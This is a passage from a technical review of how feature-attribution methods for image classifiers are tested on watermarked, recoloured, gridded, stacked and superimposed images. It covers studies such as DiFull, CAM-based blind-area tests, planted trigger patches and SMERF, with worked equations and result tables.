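The researchers then explained the same test images with and without the watermark, using integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and deconvolution (a variant of the gradient that passes back only non-negative values). They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means that the watermark's pixels were rated no more important than average.

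If the maps highlight what is informative, this ratio should be high mainly in the first setting. If they also highlight suppressors, it should be high in the second too, because a network can use the watermark's visible strokes to remove the watermark from the animal. The ratio should be high only in the third setting if the maps respond to novelty, and in all three if they highlight whatever stands out.

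The results for watermarked images, averaged over cats and dogs, were:

| Method | Informative | Uninformative | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter (ignores the network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Image itself (ignores the network) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

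Without the watermark, the same area scored about 1.0 to 1.2 for every method. The watermark therefore received roughly twice the average importance in most cases, whether or not it had been useful in training. It covers 12% of the image, so a ratio of 1.8 gives it about 22% of the total importance.

Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained. With all three settings combined, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%, but this comparison excludes the networks that had never seen a watermark. With those networks excluded from the first comparison too, the watermark's presence explains 61% to 70%, so the contrast is at least as strong.

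The 2% to 3% figure somewhat understates the role of training because it includes test images without a watermark, where there was little difference. A better comparison is how much the ratio rose when the researchers added the watermark to an image. This rise was 14% larger for integrated gradients and 41% larger for LRP-αβ when the watermark had been informative during training. What the networks had learned affected the maps, but an analyst could not have told from one map whether the watermark had been informative or useless.

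The watermark's importance scores depended more on whether it was new to the network than on whether it was useful. Every method gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained on images without watermarks. Tests on mixtures may have the same problem, because a classifier trained on clean digits has not been trained on overlapping ones.

High importance for the watermark is not necessarily an error in these networks, though. A network that has never seen a watermark has had no chance to learn to ignore it, so the watermark may change its output. The researchers had each test image with and without the watermark and could have measured this change, but they report only how well the networks separated cats from dogs. That measure would stay the same if the watermark raised every image's score for "dog" by the same amount.

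The study used one standard convolutional architecture and the methods' default settings. It also didn't compare the importance assigned to the watermark with the importance assigned to the animals, which may have been as high or higher.

### What absolute values hide

Both XAI-TRIS and the watermark study discard the signs of the importance scores. The remaining magnitudes measure how much a pixel matters regardless of class, which is reasonable for testing whether a map highlights a watermark at all. On mixtures, however, the sign often distinguishes the two components.

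In the three-pixel example with mixing weights $w$ and $1-w$, the lead of class A over class B is

$$S_A - S_B = 3w - 3(1-w).$$

The first term comes from the pixel that only $a$ covers and the second from the pixel that only $b$ covers. With signs, the map separates the pictures perfectly, because one counts for A and the other against it. Without signs, the two pixels' importance scores are in the ratio $w$ to $1-w$, the same ratio as their brightness, so a correct map looks like one that copies the brightness.

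Discarding the signs may also have hidden differences between the networks in the watermark study. The watermark's pixels should push fairly consistently towards "dog" in networks that had learned to associate it with dogs, but sometimes towards "dog" and sometimes away from it in networks for which the watermark was useless. Over many images, these opposing pushes should largely cancel out, which averages of absolute values cannot show. When Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, the maps changed mainly in their signs, so the watermark study may have discarded the part of the maps that best reflected training.

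### The same pictures with inverted colours

The watermark brightened pixels and added sharp edges. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the newly trained networks performed almost as before.

For Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients did the same in the two settings where the training images included watermarks, and showed no clear change in the third. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as did the Laplace filter, which responds to edges and gives the same result with either code.

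A one-pixel classifier shows how this can happen. Let its score be $ux$, where $x$ is brightness and $u$ is a fixed weight. Under the reversed code, the input is $v = 1 - x$, and a classifier that gives the same answers up to a constant computes $-uv$. Gradient × input then gives

$$u\,x \quad\text{before and}\quad -u\,(1-x) \quad\text{after.}$$

For a bright pixel with $x = 0.9$, the absolute importance falls from $0.9u$ to $0.1u$. For a dark pixel with $x = 0.1$, it rises from $0.1u$ to $0.9u$. The bright pixel was nine times as important as the dark one and is now one ninth as important, although the picture and the classifier's behaviour are the same.

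The baseline for integrated gradients was 0 in both experiments, but 0 means black in the normal code and white in the reversed one. The method therefore compared the image with black in one experiment and with white in the other. If the baseline had stayed black, the importance in this example would have remained $ux$. The reversal shows that, with default settings, the map depends heavily on an arbitrary choice about how to store the picture, but it doesn't prove that integrated gradients ignores the network.

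In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole photographs, using 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one setting, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class, so they had relied heavily on brightness. But four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures than in darker ones, regardless of how the network was trained.

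Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use lightness, as expected of a map that reflects what a network has learned.

### Whether a map found the decisive picture or the brighter one

In a mixture with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the brighter component is usually the decisive one, so a map that only copies brightness will highlight the right picture. The better ratings that people gave to explanations of unequally weighted drawings are therefore hard to interpret, because brightness could have helped both the methods and the viewers.

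Brightness can also be a legitimate reason for a high score. A classifier that adds up evidence from ink gets more evidence from darker or thicker strokes on paper, or from brighter strokes on a black background. The tester therefore needs mixtures in which the dimmer digit determines the classifier's output. Some pairs should provide them, because the classifier may recognise one digit more easily than the other.

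If the classifier in the three-pixel example responded twice as strongly to the first pixel, so that $S_A = 4x_1 - x_3$, the predicted class would change at $w = 0.375$ instead of 0.5. With weights of 0.4 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$, the mixture is (0.4, 1.0, 0.6) and the scores are 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. The classifier predicts A although $a$ is the dimmer picture, and removing $a$ changes the prediction to B. Gradient × input gives the first pixel 1.6 and the third −0.6, which correctly favours $a$. A brightness map gives them 0.4 and 0.6, which favours $b$.

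A test on real digits could work as follows:

1. For many pairs of digits, vary the mixing weights and find where the predicted class changes.
2. Collect mixtures at 0.4 and 0.6 in which the dimmer digit gives the predicted class, and use the removal test to confirm that it alone is decisive.
3. Collect an equal number at the same weights in which the brighter digit is decisive, matching the two groups for the amount of ink in each digit.
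4. For every map, compare the average signed importance of the pixels that only one digit covers, leaving out those where they overlap.
5. Score a brightness map and an edge filter in the same way.

A method that only follows brightness would choose the right digit whenever the brighter digit is decisive and the wrong one whenever the dimmer digit is. A faithful method should do well in both cases, so the tester should report them separately. Otherwise, a method that only follows brightness could get an excellent average on a collection where the dimmer digit is rarely decisive.

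The tester can also keep the image fixed and change the task, as Yona and Greenfeld did with added shapes. For example, the tester could mix a digit at 0.7 with a garment at 0.3, then train one network to classify the digit and another to classify the garment. A map that follows brightness would highlight the digit for both networks. This design guarantees many cases in which the dimmer component matters. But it tests networks trained on mixtures, and the garment network may learn to use the digit's pixels to subtract the digit.

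### Information in the data or use by the model

XAI-TRIS marks the pixels that contain information about the class. Clark and colleagues argue that many people expect an explanation to highlight these pixels, and that a benchmark can check this objectively, unlike faithfulness. They accept that a classifier may use only some of the marked pixels, and that a map showing only those would be equally correct. Some of their scores allow for this more than others.

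None of the scores accounts for a classifier that uses pixels outside the marked set. For example, *EXACT* describes an older dataset in which each 8×8 image contains a signal of two blobs on the left and a distractor of two blobs along the top, with the two patterns overlapping in the top left corner. The distractor is unrelated to the class, but a classifier can use its blob outside the corner, called a suppressor, to remove the distractor's effect on the overlap. A faithful map would highlight that blob, and the benchmark would count this as an error.

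The same disagreement exists for Shapley values. Calculating them requires a choice about how to fill in absent features. One approach ignores the features that are present, which can create inputs that never occur. The other uses only values that fit the present features. Suppose a model's output is $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The first approach gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the model doesn't use $x_2$. The second divides the credit equally, because either feature is enough to predict the output.

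Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither approach is better in general. One worked better for a credit-risk model and the other for a problem in biological discovery. The disagreement has continued. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) introduces a method that estimates Shapley values from a dataset and a model's predictions, without running the model. The method can only be true to the data, because it cannot test how the model would respond to a changed input.

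Tests on superimposed images check whether an explanation identifies the picture that made the classifier choose its answer, so the explanation must be true to the model. Knowing which pixels are informative isn't enough to judge this, even if the classifier is perfectly accurate. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network can reach 100% accuracy without having learned the rule that produced the labels. It therefore designs the network as well as the data, so that the true attribution is known. However, methods may behave differently on hand-designed networks than on trained ones.

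*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassigns the labels so that a trained network can do well only by using an added feature, such as a watermark. High accuracy therefore shows that the network uses that feature. In the 80/20 setting of the watermark study, by contrast, a network could reach 80% accuracy with the watermark alone but could also use the animal, so the labels didn't determine how much it relied on each.

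For an ordinary trained network, the tester can directly measure how much it uses particular pixels. Han and Kim (2026) did this in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* for two networks that estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. They first measured how much of each map's highlighted area fell within an expert's outline of the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps this blood. The overlap was 3.6 times the level for random maps in one network and 4.2 times in the other, so the networks look similar by this measure.

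They then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and, as a control, replaced an equal area outside the ventricle. Replacing the ventricle changed the first network's prediction twice as much as the control did, and the second network's six times as much. For the first network, neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered in 62% of cases. In those cases, its maps still overlapped with the ventricle 3.4 times as much as random maps did. The two networks needed different attribution methods, so comparing them also compares the methods, but the overlap result involves only one network and one method.

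The result of such a removal test depends on how much the tester removes. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only the two video frames that the expert had outlined, the first network's prediction changed no more than it did with the control. The network could still estimate the answer from the other 30 frames, which showed the ventricle.

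## Composite images whose parts do not overlap

When a tester places two pictures side by side, or pastes one over part of the other, every pixel comes from a single picture. Adding the pictures together instead mixes them wherever they overlap. With a single source for each pixel, the tester can identify exactly which pixels an explanation highlights in the wrong picture. For example, an explanation of the answer "dog" might highlight part of a boat in the neighboring picture.

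The classifier may have used the highlighted boat, so highlighting it isn't necessarily an error. Some researchers therefore alter the network so that part of the picture cannot affect its answer, and others train it to depend on an object they have chosen.

### Grids with a separate output for each cell

In the grid pointing game, the tester shows a classifier a 2×2 grid of photographs from four classes and explains one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the matching cell:

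$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)},$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that this score can penalise a correct explanation. One of their grids had different kinds of dog in opposite corners. The classifier recognised each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the lower dog's features also affected the classifier's output for the upper dog's class. An accurate map for that class would highlight both dogs and therefore receive a lower score.

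In DiFull, a test by Rao and colleagues, the network's convolutional layers process each cell of the composite image separately, and each cell has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. Nothing outside a cell can change that cell's scores, so a map that explains those scores is wrong if it assigns importance to anything outside the cell. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 attributions per method. They also put two photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

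The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient × input and integrated gradients all scored close to 1. Grad-CAM often highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score.

Grad-CAM makes this mistake because it gives each feature map a single weight for all positions. Suppose a feature map has one value per cell, with 2 for the top-left and bottom-right photographs and 0 for the others. The top-left head has a gradient of 1 for its own cell and 0 for the rest, which Grad-CAM averages to get a weight of 0.25. Multiplying the map by this weight gives 0.5 in both corners and a score of 0.5. Multiplying each value by its own gradient instead gives 2 in the top-left cell, 0 elsewhere and a score of 1. If the two photographs were identical, Grad-CAM could never score above 0.5.

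A high score on DiFull is weak evidence that a map is good. The gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero, so gradient methods score 1 whatever their maps look like inside the connected cell. A method that scattered importance at random within that cell would also score 1. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the extended version of the study, calls a high score necessary but not sufficient.

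The extended version also shows that a method can pass on one network and fail on another that computes the same function. It adds two neurons that each sum the activity in the disconnected cells, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, so their effects cancel. A common LRP rule passes importance back only through positive contributions. If the connected cell contributes 5 and the added neurons contribute 100 and −100, the rule leaves out the −100 and assigns 100/105, or 95%, of the importance to cells that have no effect. LRP with this rule had been the best method overall on the original network.

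### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the final part of the network. Gradient × input and integrated gradients usually trace the answer back to the pixels, which is harder. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues applied each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

Much of the difference between some methods disappeared when they were compared at the same layer. In the grid pointing game, gradient × input and integrated gradients did poorly at the input, with positive scores almost as likely outside the right cell as inside it. At the last layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also did badly at the input, where its median score was below the 0.25 that a uniform map would score. The extended study found similar trends across seven networks.

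Blurring the pixel-level maps also brought them closer to Grad-CAM's. The researchers compared how well integrated gradients at the input and Grad-CAM at the last layer located the right cell in each grid. In the VGG19 network, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 after blurring with a 129-pixel-wide filter. In ResNet152 it rose from 0.16 to 0.48. Some of the apparent disagreement between the methods was therefore fine-grained noise.

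The comparison of methods on superimposed digits had the same imbalance. LIME changed regions of the input, while Grad-CAM and PIQ started from features deep in the network.

### A network with a blind area

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied Grad-CAM and its relatives on a network that cannot use the bottom of the picture. They began with a mathematical argument about a small network that has one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero and drew all the other weights at random. If the network has $V > 20$ filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ is at least

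$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2 .$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image that the filters cover at that position, $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black.

In a random network, Grad-CAM's weight for each feature map is as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at any position is positive about half the time. Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, which leaves a positive average. The bound depends on the brightness of the patch but not on its position, so it is the same in both halves of the image, even though the network uses only one of them.

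The theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a modified VGG16 network on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer produces a 14×14 grid, and they permanently disconnected the lowest nine rows from the rest of the network. Because the filters overlap, pixels some way below the remaining five rows can still affect the answer, and only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) have no influence. The network still named the correct class for 66.5% of test images, compared with 71.5% without the disconnection.

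They then made test images with one object in the visible area and another of the same class in the blind area. One set, STACK-MIX, combines pairs of ImageNet photographs, and the other, STACK-GEN, comes from an image generator. (They describe the first set as a "superposition" of images, but the photographs are stacked and don't overlap.) For a map $\Lambda$, they measured

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{blind}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2},$$

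where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. A shorter version published in 2025, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, gives these averages, multiplied by 100:

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
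| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each score is the square root of the blind area's share of the map's squared importance, multiplied by 100, not its share of the total importance. A uniform map would score $\sqrt{54/224} = 0.49$, or 49 on this scale, so EigenCAM did slightly worse than a map with no information. Grad-CAM clearly favoured the visible area, but a map with its average score of 22.7 still has about 5% of its squared importance in the blind area, where the correct amount is zero.

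HiResCAM scores exactly zero because it multiplies each feature by its own gradient, as in the second calculation for the grid above. But it leaves everything below roughly the top 80 pixel rows blank, because every feature in the lowest nine rows has a gradient of zero. Pixels down to row 170 can still affect the answer through the overlapping filters, so a blank area on a coarse map doesn't prove that the pixels beneath it had no influence.

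Nobody would normally disconnect part of a network like this, but training can produce a milder version of the problem. If the small digit classifier in the 2023 mixture study learned to rely mainly on the top of a digit, Grad-CAM might still highlight similar strokes lower down that hardly affected its output.

### Planted triggers

Researchers can also leave the network intact and train it to react to a patch. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. For each trigger, they pasted a 64×64-pixel patch at a random place in one of every 3,000 training images and changed the label. The trained network then classified 95.8% of test images with a smiley-face patch as "bullfrog" and 93.3% of those with a clownfish patch as "albatross".

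The test covered sixteen attribution methods, two networks and 100 images containing such patches. Each method's score was the correlation between its map and a mask with 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat an edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods beat the edge detector on average, but only modestly.

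An earlier version of the comparison used the average absolute difference between the map and the mask, and included a blank map of zeros as a control. All but one of the methods did worse than the blank map almost every time, partly because of how error was measured. The patch covers 8.2% of the image, so a blank map has an average error of 0.082. A map with 1 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else shows exactly where the trigger is, but its error is higher, at 0.092. Correlation, the later measure, is fairer because it gives this map a perfect score of 1.

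The mask isn't always complete either, because two of the four patch triggers work only in images of a particular class. For example, a green star makes the network answer "orangutan" only when the picture shows a wallet. The network's answer then depends on both the star and the wallet, so a faithful map could highlight both. Occlusion is also well suited to a compact square patch, but Casper and colleagues warn that it has known difficulties with very small features, large features and sets of features.

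### When several regions decide together

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested this kind of joint dependence with a benchmark called SMERF. Its 64×64 images show up to three white objects on black: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers trained networks on seven different rules, for example:

- The answer is 1 if the large box is present.
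- The answer is 1 if both boxes are present.
- If the small box is present, the answer is 1 when the large box is also there and 0 when it isn't. If there is no small box, the letter decides.

Each network followed its rule almost perfectly on new images of every combination of objects that the rule covers. A map counted as a success if more than half of its importance fell on the objects that mattered.

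When a single object decided the answer, most methods succeeded on average, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Scores were lower for images with more objects, even though the extra objects did not affect the answer. This matters for superimposed images because they always contain a second object.

Every method did worse when the answer depended on several objects. With one exception, no method succeeded on all the relevant combinations of objects for any of the five complex rules. Integrated gradients had been among the best methods, but in the printed examples it highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a viewer could not tell from those maps which rule the network had learned. Using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds lowered the scores further.

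The check on the networks' answers shows that they follow the rule, but not that the networks' internal scores ignore the irrelevant objects. Under the third rule, for example, a network given an image with a B and a small box could add 1 to its score for the B and subtract 3 for the box, giving −2 and the correct answer, 0. Removing the B would not change the answer, even though the B contributed to the score. An exact map of these contributions would put a quarter of its importance, by absolute size, on the B, and Kim and colleagues would penalize the map for that quarter. Some of the fall in the explanation methods' scores under complex rules may come from cases like this.

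### One photograph with two likely answers

Ordinary photographs sometimes contain two objects that could each be the classifier's answer. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) explain a classifier's predictions for a photograph of a sundae, which were "ice cream" with probability 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" with probability 0.44. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask that keeps the probability of a chosen class close to its original value. It fills the rest of the picture with blurred and distorted versions of the same photograph.

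SEAMS ran once for each class, with no other changes. The "ice cream" mask used 1.6% of the image and fell on the white scoop. The "chocolate sauce" mask used 1.4% and fell on the brown drizzle. This resembles the control in which a tester requests the losing class from a mixture of digits. SEAMS has an advantage over PIQ in such a test because it doesn't learn from examples what each class looks like, so its mask can't be a typical scoop learned from other images.

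It is a single example without a known answer, and Trędowicz and colleagues don't report how the two probabilities change when the scoop or the drizzle is removed. The small masks also depend on the background. On ten other test images, the average class probability of the masked picture was 0.93 with a blurred background but only 0.68 with plain grey. A blurred sundae still contains patches of white and brown, which may help the classifier.

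SEAMS also tends to mark only one or a few of several similar objects, such as the strawberries in a basket, because one can be enough to preserve the answer. So an object outside the mask may still have influenced the original prediction.

### When two sources share pixels

None of these tests shows whether a method can separate two pictures that occupy the same pixels. Grad-CAM can pass the grid pointing game with a blurry patch over the right cell, but a patch that size would cover both digits in a superimposed pair. The smoothing that improved integrated gradients would also merge the strokes of the two digits, because its filter was 129 pixels wide for cells of 224 pixels, which corresponds to 16 pixels on a 28-pixel digit.

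DiFull's guarantee also has no equivalent for mixtures. Disconnecting a cell means setting the weights for its pixels to zero. Where two superimposed pictures overlap, zeroing those weights would remove both, so the tester can't disconnect only one.

A tester could still measure how much the overlap matters. On a black background, adding two digits that don't touch gives the same image as pasting them side by side. Using a classifier trained on digits in many positions, the tester could start with a 0 and a 7 well apart on a wide canvas and move them together a few pixels at a time. At each step, the tester would use the removal test to find the decisive digit and score the map only on pixels that only one digit covers. If the decisive digit stayed the same but the map's score fell, the method would be having trouble with the overlap, though part of the fall could come from the classifier,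 whose internal features may change as the strokes begin to cross.
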